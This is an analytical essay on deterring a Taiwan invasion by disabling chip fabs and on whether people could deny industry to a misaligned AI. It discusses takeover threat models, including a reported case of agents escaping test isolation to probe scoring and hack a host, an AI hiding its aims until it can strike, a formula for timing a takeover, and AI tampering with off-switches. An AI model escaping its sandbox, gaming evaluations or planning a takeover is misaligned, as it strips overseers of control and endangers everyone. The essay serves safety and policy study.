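A threat to destroy Taiwan's chip plants is useful only if it deters an invasion. Once Chinese troops have landed, carrying out the threat cannot make them leave, and Taiwan's leaders would only be deciding whether the occupied island keeps its chip industry. Suppose they value keeping the plants at 20, because of the jobs and the chance of getting the island back, and value denying them to China at 5. They would be better off by 15 if they left the plants intact. If Beijing can work this out in advance, it will ignore the threat.

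McKinney says one inspiration for the proposal was *The Three-Body Problem*, a Chinese science fiction series in which humanity holds off an alien invasion by threatening to expose both civilisations to destruction. He says the difficulty is making such a threat credible. In the last novel, the job of carrying out the threat passes to a new person. The aliens correctly judge that she will not do it, and they attack within minutes.

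Taiwan's leaders could publicly commit to destroying the plants, as McKinney and Harris recommend, which would make it harder to back down. But politicians keep such promises partly because they fear losing office, and an invasion might remove them anyway. The leaders would also need TSMC's staff to cooperate or stand aside, which German managers did not do in 1945 when they hid the explosives meant for demolition.

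Another solution is to give the decision to someone who cares more about denying the fabs to China and loses less by destroying them. Colby's version is easier to believe in one respect, because it gives the decision to the United States, which meets both conditions. But the United States would still lose its main supplier of advanced chips, and its president would have to order an attack on a friendly democracy that was fighting to survive.

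By 2024 McKinney had come to prefer a remote shut-off by ASML. That threat should be easier to believe than a threat to destroy the plants, because a shut-off breaks nothing and so the people who order it give up much less. But this preference partly conflicts with his argument to Flournoy's side of the debate that the deterrent is strong because it guarantees an invader "no functional fabs" ever. A locked scanner is still intact, and the invader may hope to unlock it.

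### What an automatic trigger would cost

An automatic trigger takes the decision away from people who might lose their nerve, but it might also fire when there is no invasion. If the chance of a false alarm is p each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the mechanism had a 1 in 200 chance each year of going off by mistake in peacetime, the chance that it would wreck Taiwan's main industry this way within 20 years would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 percent. To keep the 20-year chance below 1 percent, the yearly chance would have to be no more than about 1 in 2,000. Nobody could establish that by testing, since a single trigger would have to run for thousands of years, so engineers would have to rely on their understanding of how it might fail.

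If losing TSMC would cost the world $2 trillion, as Flournoy said, a yearly false-alarm chance of 1 in 200 has an expected cost of $10 billion a year. If a war over Taiwan would cost $10 trillion, the trigger would have to reduce the yearly chance of an invasion by 0.1 percentage points to pay for itself, for example from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. It is not absurd to hope for that reduction. The calculation leaves out the lives a war would take. It also leaves out lost output after the first year and the fact that Taiwan would bear far more than its share of the cost of a mistake.

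The 1 in 200 figure is only an illustration. The real chance would depend on what the trigger responded to, and some of the signs of an invasion can also appear in peacetime. Chinese ships and aircraft regularly surround Taiwan for exercises, earthquakes cut power and communications, and anchors break undersea cables. In January 2024, Taiwan's defence ministry sent phones across the island an English-language warning of a missile overhead when China had launched a satellite. Someone in Beijing might also set off the trigger deliberately to ruin Taiwan without fighting.

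Requiring a person to confirm the invasion first would keep many false alarms from triggering the destruction of the plants. But that person could refuse, so Beijing would again have to guess whether they would go through with it. Requiring several people to agree would prevent more mistakes but also give Beijing more reason to doubt the threat.

False alarms would be far less serious with a reversible method. If a remote shut-off stopped the scanners by mistake and ASML restarted them three days later, the loss might be similar to the $85 million that a computer virus cost TSMC in 2018, which is about 0.004% of $2 trillion. With losses that small, an owner could accept a much more sensitive trigger.

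### What past crises can tell us

If Pham and Scholten are right that supply chains already discourage an invasion, demolishing the plants is largely unnecessary. They argue that peace depends less on how much countries trade than on whether the goods rely on chokepoints outside the invader's control.

Their study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), tests this by examining whether international crises escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers record the conditions present in each case, such as a particular kind of trade, and look for combinations that consistently accompany an outcome. The study concludes that complex supply chains on the whole make peace more likely, and that bringing production home can unintentionally harm peace. It then uses the chip industry and relations among Taipei, Beijing and Washington to illustrate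 how the mechanism might work.

This is not a regression, and it does not estimate how much a chokepoint reduces the chance of war. A basic measure in such work is consistency, which in its simplest form is

consistency = cases with both the condition and the outcome / all cases with the condition

Suppose that 18 of 20 crises between countries linked by complex supply chains did not escalate, giving a consistency of 0.9. If 85 percent of all other crises also ended without escalation, the supply chains might have made very little difference. Countries that share complex supply chains also tend to be rich, and many are allies, so they have other reasons not to fight. China and Taiwan are unusual in being both closely tied by trade and hostile.

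A study of crises also leaves out disputes that never became crises. If trade keeps disputes from escalating that far, its effect could be larger than such a study finds. And no earlier crisis involved anything quite like EUV lithography.

CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* reports an estimate by Ling Feng, Qiuyue Huang and two colleagues that doubling the trade between two countries reduces the probability of a militarised conflict between them by roughly 30 percent. If the risk of war over Taiwan were 1 percent a year, a reduction of that size would lower it to about 0.7 percent. But the estimate is an average over many pairs of countries, most of which do not claim each other's territory. Pham and Scholten would add that it counts all trade alike, and they point out that Russia's trade did not stop it from invading Ukraine.

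Neither kind of study can test the Broken Nest proposal, because too few countries have ever threatened to destroy their own industry. Sweden's wartime threat is nearly the only example. The evidence on supply chains is relevant to f, the chance that captured fabs would fail anyway, and to how much that would matter to an invader, but not to whether Beijing would believe a threat of self-destruction. Pham and Scholten therefore go well beyond what the crises they studied can show about Taiwan when they call supply chains "one of the most robust deterrents against great-power war" in decades.

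Pham and Scholten do agree with McKinney that export controls make China less dependent on foreign suppliers in peacetime, so it would have less to lose by cutting itself off in a war. They would limit the controls to technology with direct military uses and give them expiry dates. They would also spread new fabs among allies rather than rebuild the whole supply chain in the United States, which might make the country less willing to defend Taiwan. In June 2026, though, the Taipei Times reported an analyst's view that the United States would rely heavily on Taiwan's hardware makers for many years.

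American policy has meanwhile moved toward both looser and tighter export controls. According to Pham and Scholten, the United States lifted its restrictions on chip-design software in July 2025, and by June 2026 it had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to about ten Chinese companies. Six months later Congress was close to tightening the rules on servicing China's lithography machines. Pham and Scholten concede that tighter controls could be the better choice if one expects a war soon, because China would have to fight it with worse chips.

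## Whether people would act in time against a misaligned AI

If China invaded Taiwan, Taiwan's government might hesitate to disable the fabs, but it would know it was under attack and by whom. A misaligned AI could gain control of industry without anything as obvious as an invasion, while the people able to stop it disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

Nobody has tried to deny industry to an AI, so the evidence about how it would go is mainly scenario analysis, role-playing exercises and policy design, plus a few incidents from 2026 that resemble parts of the problem. This evidence can help find weak points in a plan, but it cannot give reliable odds.

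Denial also has a deadline, because an AI could spend its time building replacements for whatever people might withhold. It works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to shut down < time until the AI no longer needs people

### Why denial could work

The case for denial is strong as long as AI systems run on machines that people own, power and repair. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, production and electricity. People still run all five. Because the AI would need all of them, people might have to withhold only one, although Gruetzemacher warns that a subset could be enough to keep an AI running in a single region.

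People also start out inside the buildings, an advantage that Taiwan's defenders would soon lose. An AI cannot run on chips that have no electricity, however clever it is, and Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI that runs only in data centres. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, so they have no obvious motive to make the problem look easy.

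The supply of new chips is even easier to interrupt, because it comes from a few dozen advanced fabs. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If that is right, an AI that turned against everyone now would soon be without power and spare parts.

A government can get an AI model withdrawn quickly when one company controls the model and obeys. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Anthropic objected to the order but followed it, and the models did nothing to resist.

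### Agreements to stop making or running AI chips

Under several proposals, governments would act before a dangerous AI exists. Barnett and colleagues rate how ready the technology is for each measure a halt might need, and they give shutting down fabs their top rating. Rival countries could use satellite images and electricity use to check that a fab had stopped. One of their plans is a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. They think this might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips, and that one country might impose it alone as a last resort. But a country could close fabs beyond its borders only by force or by cutting off their supplies, and the owners would probably resist either.

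The moratorium would also have to come soon. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years, or about 10 percent a month. At that rate, if negotiations took a year, roughly three times as much computing power would exist when production stopped.

MIRI researchers have also drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing anyone may use to train an AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about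 $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions at first, and the coalition could eventually disrupt their projects.

The draft treaty leaves existing chips running so that people can keep using the AI they have. Scher and colleagues admit that a country that abandoned the treaty could therefore move quickly. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

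Governments could sign an agreement on AI development before chips with built-in off-switches are available. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most ways of checking compliance need years of research, but that inspectors could often visit data centres and count the chips instead. Inspection would become harder as better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of about three each year according to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 in five years, and controlling a few large sites would no longer be enough.

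All these agreements work best before anyone has trained a dangerous model. After that, governments would have to control the running of AI systems as well as their training, and Scher and colleagues expect this to require much more invasive measures.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, another plan that Barnett and colleagues assess, states would deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage the projects. The threats would be aimed at governments, so they would not directly restrain an AI that had already escaped its government's control. States that spied on each other's data centres for this purpose might notice trouble sooner. But they would also have good reason to hide and fortify their own, which would make those sites harder to shut down if the AI inside turned out to be misaligned.

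### Recognising an attack

In 2025 the American research organisation RAND ran four exercises in which people played the US president's senior security advisers during an AI crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). The scenario began after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack without anyone directing them, and that the agents had spread around the world and begun to take control of factories.

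The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to mobilise quickly to prevent a move on Taiwan. If an AI had launched it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They could hardly do both, and if they guessed wrong, they could lose the partner they most needed. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

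These results come from role-play, and current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places. The scenario may also have been easier than a real crisis, because the AI attacked openly and the players got a definite answer after a week.

An incident in July 2026 is somewhat encouraging. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during an internal test and got onto the internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, so a defender does not always need to identify an attacker before acting. But OpenAI took another four days to trace the attack to its own agents. Investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test would score them. They had no evident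 plan to take over anything, and agents with such a plan might be much more careful.

People might lose control of AI without any attack. Gruetzemacher describes a scenario that takes years, in which companies and governments come to depend on AI and their staff forget how to manage without it. Each step might look like an ordinary business decision, and there would be no obvious day to shut anything down.

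### An AI that waits

A misaligned AI might cooperate until it no longer needed people. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, governments give an AI factories and robots for years because it seems helpful and they fear falling behind their rivals. It kills almost everyone only after the robots can run the economy, when it no longer needs anything people could withhold. The scenario is fictional, and its plausibility depends on whether an AI could hide its aims for years from people trying to discover them.

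Waiting is also risky for the AI, since its developers might discover its aims, retrain it or replace it. Suppose a takeover would succeed with probability p₁ today and p₂ in n years, and that the AI has a chance r each year of losing its opportunity. If it cares only about succeeding eventually, it does better to wait when

p₂ × (1 − r)ⁿ > p₁

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI's chance of success is 20 percent if it acts now and 90 percent if it acts in three years. Let r be the chance each year that it loses the opportunity to act. If r is 20 percent, waiting gives the AI a 46 percent chance overall, so it should wait. If r is 50 percent, waiting gives it only an 11 percent chance, so if it acts at all, it should act now.

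Good monitoring and frequent replacement could therefore push a misaligned AI to act early. Gruetzemacher likewise suggests that an AI that knows it will be replaced may take large risks. An early attempt would still be dangerous, but it would come while people still controlled the power supply and the repair crews. Developers often replace their models, sometimes within months. But replacement protects people only if the new model does not share the old one's aims, and AI systems increasingly help build their successors.

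### Who would give the order, and who would obey it

Laws rarely specify who may stop an AI. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when the system may restart. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act went before the US Congress in July 2026, but by October Congress had created no federal system for stopping AI.

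Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. That figure probably overstates the problem, because a system stopped early may never cause a harm worth reporting. Cases involving autonomous agents usually lacked a technical means of stopping the system, while cases of economic and informational harm mostly lacked the legal authority to do so.

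People may fail to act even when they can see the danger and are allowed to stop it. Perez illustrates this with the case of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, but none of them pressed the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

Deciding to shut down a data centre would be far less simple. The players in RAND's exercises thought the US government was poorly equipped to shut down compromised machines and would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that built and operated them. An owner asked to close a profitable site on uncertain evidence has reason to demand more proof. A government that believes it controls the AI, and depends on it for defence, may guard the site against anyone who tries to close it. Countries that have agreed to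 shut down together might each wait for the others to go first. The staff might also refuse, as many German managers did when Hitler ordered their factories destroyed in 1945.

Some people might help the AI because it paid or threatened them. Many would do paid work without asking who the employer was, as people already do for companies they know little about. Others might not realize they were helping an AI, because an order for pumps or circuit boards looks the same whether a person or an AI placed it. Barnett and colleagues suggest checking that customers of cloud computing, banking and online work platforms are human, and running publicity campaigns that urge people not to cooperate. Both seem worth trying, but the checks would miss an AI that acted through a willing human, and a campaign would not stop people who do not know they are working for an AI.

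A general refusal to work for a misaligned AI would have to be almost universal to stop it, because an AI that needed 30 million workers would need less than 1 percent of the world's labour force of more than 3.5 billion. A refusal by specialists would be more effective because they are few and hard to replace. If the roughly 10,000 engineers who support ASML's machines refused to work for an AI, it could not easily recruit substitutes from the general public, though it might try to learn enough to instruct untrained workers.

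Shut-off systems are also vulnerable because they are themselves computers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) warns that a misaligned AI might manipulate a mechanism for disabling chips remotely. The AI could use it to disable computers that people rely on, including those they need to fight back, which would be worse than the mechanism simply failing. The paper therefore says such mechanisms may be justified only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and then only for a narrow set of uses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still lists as open questions how to secure an off-switch against a misaligned AI, who would control it, and how to avoid costly false alarms.

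### What a shutdown would cost people

People who shut off an AI's electricity would have to live without that electricity too, unlike a retreating army that wrecks a power station and leaves the area. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that once AI is part of power grids, communications and finance, people may be unable to shut it down without disrupting civilisation. Gruetzemacher expects that an emergency shutdown of power and production would affect billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. Even a few days without digital networks could cause severe shortages, because supply chains depend on them.

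The players in RAND's exercises did not know how much harm their own emergency measures would do, and asked for estimates. Without them, leaders cannot tell how certain they need to be before acting. Suppose a shutdown would cost C lives, a successful takeover would cost L, and the shutdown has a chance s of preventing it. If leaders want to minimise expected deaths, they should act when the probability of a takeover is greater than

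C / (s × L)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that cutting power across a continent would kill 10 million people and have a 10 percent chance of stopping an AI that would otherwise kill 8 billion. Leaders should act if they think a takeover is more than 1.25 percent likely. If stockpiles of food and medicine reduced the deaths from the shutdown to 2 million, the threshold would fall to 0.25 percent.

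Few leaders would act at 1.25 percent, because the shutdown would almost certainly cause deaths that people would blame on them, whereas the takeover might never have happened. Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence before anyone takes such a step, but concedes that it may be impossible to get quickly. The calculation also depends heavily on s, and the best study of last-resort measures suggests that s is low.

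That study is Vermeer (2025), *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, which RAND published. It considers an AI that has spread, or soon will, around the world and threatens human survival, and examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice:

- *Nuclear explosions in space*, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 of them. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, the electricity grid would suffer badly, and other nuclear powers could mistake the operation for a first strike.
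- *A global internet shutdown*, to keep copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. The internet has too many alternative routes for this to work completely. It would not remove the AI from any machine, and people would have to organise the rest of their response without the internet.
- *Specialised AI tools* that compete with the AI for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer finds these relatively more promising but highly speculative, since a tool powerful enough to win might also be difficult to control.

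Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, so preventing such a crisis is essential. This conclusion applies to a late stage, when the AI can already survive without human maintainers and withholding human labour would no longer stop it. Vermeer also leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, but says these would probably be better whenever people can identify specific targets. The study is therefore evidence that people must act early, and it does not show that early action would fail.

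### Preparing to act early

Many of these difficulties have partial remedies, but governments and companies would need to prepare most of them before a crisis. Early warning would give people more time to act. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and checking models' abilities at agreed points, Perez reports. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Evaluators could notice worrying behaviour before a model gained access to much of the economy. However, they could do so only at companies that let them in, and an AI good at concealment might pass their tests.

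Agreeing in advance on who decides would save time because officials would not have to argue about whether they were allowed to act, though it would not make them use their authority. Perez proposes that the law require operators to keep a working means of stopping an AI agent at every site where possible, and give officials emergency powers over the underlying infrastructure. The players in RAND's exercises wanted a detailed response plan and a private channel to China so that the two governments could discuss the subject before an attack.

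The least disruptive measures should generally come first. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. They cost little to set up, and operators can reset them quickly. Against an AI that is resisting, Gruetzemacher would first monitor it more closely and isolate specific systems, then cut networks and computing power, and shut down electricity and production only as a last resort. As with a chip fab, officials could take the easily reversed steps on weaker evidence.

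This approach has two drawbacks when the opponent can adapt. A mild first step may warn the AI and give it time to prepare for the next one. A measure that is technically easy to reverse may also be unsafe to reverse, because restoring power would restart the AI if it were still on the machines. Gruetzemacher would keep each restriction in place until people had removed the threat. A shutdown planned for days could then last for months, and hospitals and food suppliers would be among those waiting for it to end. Stockpiles and backup systems would help people endure this, and leaders who knew about them would probably be more willing to act.

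Manual controls are the best safeguard against an AI taking over the shut-off system. Gruetzemacher proposes that every large power system have a physical way to shut it down quickly that nobody can override through a computer, and that restarting it require two people in person. Some of the RAND players also wanted physical switches built into robots and other networked machines. Such controls need on-site staff willing to use them, so owners would have to keep paying those people even after robots could do the rest of the work more cheaply.

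## What a misaligned AI would have left and how long rebuilding would take

If people act in time, what they gain depends on whether they disable only the fabs that make the most advanced chips, nearly all chipmaking, or the power stations, data centres and general industry as well. Unless they also destroy the chips the AI already runs on, it can wait for new ones, but only as long as those chips last.

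### How long the surviving chips would last

If a constant share λ of the surviving chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is e^(−λt). *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses the same formula for computers on satellites that nobody can repair. The time until only a tenth of the chips remain is

t = ln(10) / λ

This is about 23 years if λ is 0.1 and 8 years if it is 0.3. Published failure rates differ by more than a factor of ten.

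GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, probably last longer under heavy use than the three years often claimed as their maximum. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traced that claim to an anonymous investor quoting an anonymous Google employee. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Companies may still replace working chips because newer ones do more for the same electricity, but an AI that could not get newer chips would have no reason to retire working ones.

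Failure counts from large computers are better evidence. Min, Wang and Chen (2026), in *SSH-Net*, analyse the Titan supercomputer, where 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs failed in nearly seven years, or roughly 3.5 percent a year. Tom's Hardware calculated a rate of about 9 percent a year from a 54-day training run that Meta described in 2024. On a newer Meta run with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and traced about 32 percent of them to the GPUs or their memory. With the usual eight GPUs per server, the yearly rate per GPU is

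2.3 / 1,000 × 365 × 0.32 / 8 ≈ 0.034

Two other sources give higher rates. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) assumes that 24 of 200 computing units would need replacing each year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report of hardware failures at 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters. The vendor had to repair many of these failures.

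| Source of the rate | λ per year | Half left after | A tenth left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, newer run | 0.034 | 20 years | 68 years |
| Titan | 0.035 | 20 years | 66 years |
| Meta, run described in 2024 | 0.09 | 8 years | 26 years |
| Turyshev's assumption | 0.12 | 6 years | 19 years |
| IBM, 2 percent a month | 0.24 | 3 years | 10 years |
| IBM, 5 percent a month | 0.62 | 1 year | 4 years |

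The longest times in the table are probably too long, because the formula assumes that chips don't age. According to Goedecke, over 95 percent of GPUs in Titan's best-cooled cages lasted three years. After six years, over 90 percent still worked in the coolest positions but only somewhat over 60 percent in the warmest. The failure rate in the warmest positions had apparently risen from under 2 percent a year to around 15 percent.

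On the other hand, an interruption often leaves the chip unharmed. *Leto* (2026) cites a set of training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, and a smaller study in which it resolved 73 percent. Someone or something still has to notice the fault. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a memory error in the Delta computer at the University of Illinois persisted for 17 days because no monitoring triggered a reset. An AI that controlled a data centre's management software could presumably do most of the monitoring and restarting itself.

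The AI could not replace a broken power supply that way. Hardware faults caused 78 percent of the interruptions in Meta's newer run, or about 0.65 per server per year. If each one permanently disabled a server, only a tenth of the servers would be left after three and a half years. That is a worst case, since many faults clear on a restart and a technician can move working parts between servers. With power, cooling and somebody to swap parts, losing 3 to 10 percent of the servers a year seems realistic, at least for the first several years.

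The repair crew could be small. Turyshev's orbital design needs 560 to 700 hours of robot work per megawatt per year, mostly for planned upgrades. A gigawatt would need roughly 230 to 330 robots, plus some in reserve. These figures are design assumptions for hardware built to suit robots. Ordinary server racks are not built that way, but an AI might get similar work from a few hundred human technicians.

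Computers can also run without a crew for a while. Microsoft's *Project Natick* ran a data centre in a sealed container on the seabed for two years, and its servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. Microsoft had expected fewer failures because oxygen, humidity, temperature swings and bumps from people replacing parts can all cause them on land.

### Losing only the leading fabs

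Losing the leading fabs would slow an AI's growth almost immediately but barely affect what it could already do. Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years. Suppose instead that all production of AI chips stopped and 5 percent of the existing chips failed each year. After two years, the AI would have 90 percent of its original computing power, about an eleventh of what it would otherwise have had. It could still run nearly as many copies of itself as before.

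Production would not stop completely, though, if older fabs survived. If new chips add an amount P of computing power each year, the total eventually settles at the level where additions match failures:

total = P / λ

With λ at 0.05, an AI has to replace only 5 percent of its computing power each year to stay the same size. In an industry growing tenfold every two years, new chips add about 120 percent of existing computing power each year. So if people shut down 96 percent of AI chip production, the remaining 4 percent would be almost enough to maintain the AI indefinitely. Fabs like SMIC's, which make fairly advanced chips with DUV scanners, might come close to supplying that much, although their chips would use more electricity for the same work.

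Better software could make up for missing chips too. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on AI algorithms because models can keep improving even when the hardware doesn't. They cite a roughly threefold yearly gain in efficiency, which would outweigh a 5 percent loss of chips many times over if it continued. Progress might well slow, since researchers need many chips to test new algorithms, and Cotra expects that an AI population would eventually exhaust the improvements available from software alone.

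Failing hardware would interfere with training new models sooner than with running existing ones. In conventional training, every chip must work at the same time. Salpekar and colleagues found that with 100,000 GPUs, something failed every 18 minutes and each recovery took up to 10 minutes, which left only 44 percent of the time for useful work. They raised this to 80 percent by letting the rest of the system continue while one part recovered. Failures disrupt running a finished model much less, because each copy needs only a small group of chips and the other copies keep running when one fails.

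An AI in this position could also take over almost everything else in the economy, including power stations, mines and robot factories, so it would probably not need to build up industry from scratch.

### Losing nearly all chipmaking

Older fabs supply the chips that control cars, machine tools, solar inverters and robots. Without these fabs, an AI could keep its data centres running but could not build much new machinery unless it salvaged chips from old equipment. A new car often contains more than a thousand chips, so there would be plenty to salvage, but most would be the wrong type for any particular job, and someone would have to remove and test them.

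The AI would still have electricity, chemical plants and machine shops, and it might find former fab workers willing to help. It would not have to copy today's fabs, whose methods are cheap only on an enormous scale. Laboratories can already draw circuits with an electron beam instead of a scanner. This is far too slow for a commercial chipmaker, but an AI that needed a few thousand chips for its robots might accept it.

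The AI's chips would keep failing while it rebuilt. China's programme suggests that a country needs roughly two decades to replace the EUV scanners it cannot buy. After 20 years, 37 percent of the AI's chips would still work if the annual failure rate, λ, were 0.05, and 14 percent if it were 0.1. At 0.3, only about one in 400 would. So unless the failure rate is near the high end, the AI could take as long as people would to rebuild advanced chipmaking and still have a substantial share of its computing power when the new fabs opened.

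### Losing power and general industry too

Without electricity, an AI would stop within hours or days, however long its chips might have lasted. Practical Engineering (2022) explains that most telecommunications sites have batteries for four to eight hours, and that data centres often have backup generators, which run until their fuel is gone.

But an AI might not need the grid. An Nvidia H100, with its share of the server around it, uses roughly 1.3 kilowatts. A 100-megawatt solar farm in a sunny place averages about 20 megawatts, enough for some 15,000 of these chips before cooling. Solar panels typically last 25 years or more. Many solar plants shut down automatically when the grid fails, so someone would have to rewire the site. They would also have to add batteries, or the AI could run only by day. A good team of electricians could probably do this work. To keep power from the AI, people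 would have to disable isolated sources as well as the grid, and prevent anyone from repairing them.

The AI's prospects would then depend mostly on who or what could do physical work for it. Without people or robots it could not replace even a fuse, but a few thousand of either could salvage refined metal and finished motors from the remains of industrial civilisation, which would be a far better start than mining ore.

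Power would also be among the slower things to expand. A new data centre can be ready in a year, but the energy infrastructure to supply it can take a decade, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. An AI in control of a region might ignore the permits and queues that account for some of that time, but it would still have to obtain transformers and turbines.

### How fast an AI-run industry could grow

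Binder has made one of the more careful estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow, using official tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it produced, output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Binder assumes AI that can do the work people do, but no other new technology.

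Growth from today's economy would start more slowly because it has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

Davidson and MacAskill, researchers at Forethought, consider even faster growth in *When will AI transform the physical world?* In the first phase they describe, AI directs human workers. Later, machines reproduce without people, and finally manufacturing places individual atoms. They discuss a case for industry doubling every week, but this is very speculative because nobody has the technology for the last phase. The first phase matters more for denial because it still depends on human workers, who could refuse to take part.

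Suppose that denial leaves a fraction b of industry working, and that this remnant doubles every d years. The time it needs to regain its original size is

years = d × log₂(1 / b)

If a thousandth of industry survives and doubles every year, recovery takes about 10 years, compared with about 20 if only a millionth survives. Destroying 99.9 percent of what remains therefore gives people only another decade, or two decades if each doubling takes two years.

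Binder's method assumes that every industry can get all the inputs it needs, so it works only if the surviving fraction is a complete economy in miniature. If one essential input is missing and has no substitute, growth stops when stocks of it run out, however fast everything else could double. For example, a thousandth of the companies that contribute to an EUV scanner could not make any scanners. People would therefore gain more by removing a few essential industries everywhere than by wrecking most of every industry.

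The same problem affects Binder's answer to the objection that some jobs may be impossible to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But if people refused to do that task, the other 19 could stop too.

A proposal for industry on the Moon gives some idea of how long rebuilding from an incomplete set of tools might take. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised a paper arguing that six generations of machines could build such an industry in "just a few decades". The first generation would make gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells, and only the sixth would make all of its own electronics. The Moon is a much worse place to build a factory than Earth, and it has no scrap to reuse. But the early generations would get electronics from Earth,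 and an AI cut off from chipmaking would have no such supply.

### Why rebuilding might be much slower

In a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of a self-sufficient AI population, one that could manage without people, within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median was 50 years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years and possible within five. Both assumed that companies would spend heavily on automation and that people would help. An AI that lost this help before it became self-sufficient would have a harder task than either considered.

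Lee worries most about robots' bodies, because a robot is of little use if an elbow motor wears out after a week and has to go back to the factory. Suppose a robot works all 168 hours of the week and then breaks down. If repairing it takes 17 hours of robot labour, including the work of making the parts, the robots spend about a tenth of their time on repairs. If it takes 168 hours, they can do nothing else, so their numbers cannot grow. Lee also expects that machines will do 99 percent of many jobs but still need a person for the rest, and that these people would have to be spread around the world, for instance at a particular mine in Chile.

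Binder thinks robot hardware is already good enough and that a lack of intelligent control has held robots back. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple split-hook prostheses. This is a good reply to doubts about robot hands, but it doesn't show how long the robots would last. Nobody has yet run a large population of general-purpose robots that maintains itself.

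Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI could not be sure it could run its whole supply chain without physically testing every part. If it killed everyone before doing so, it would risk its own survival. The essay adds that people would be more likely to notice an AI practising semiconductor manufacturing than one hiding its aims. A reader objected that the essay underrates the ways an AI could get around such problems if it really tried.

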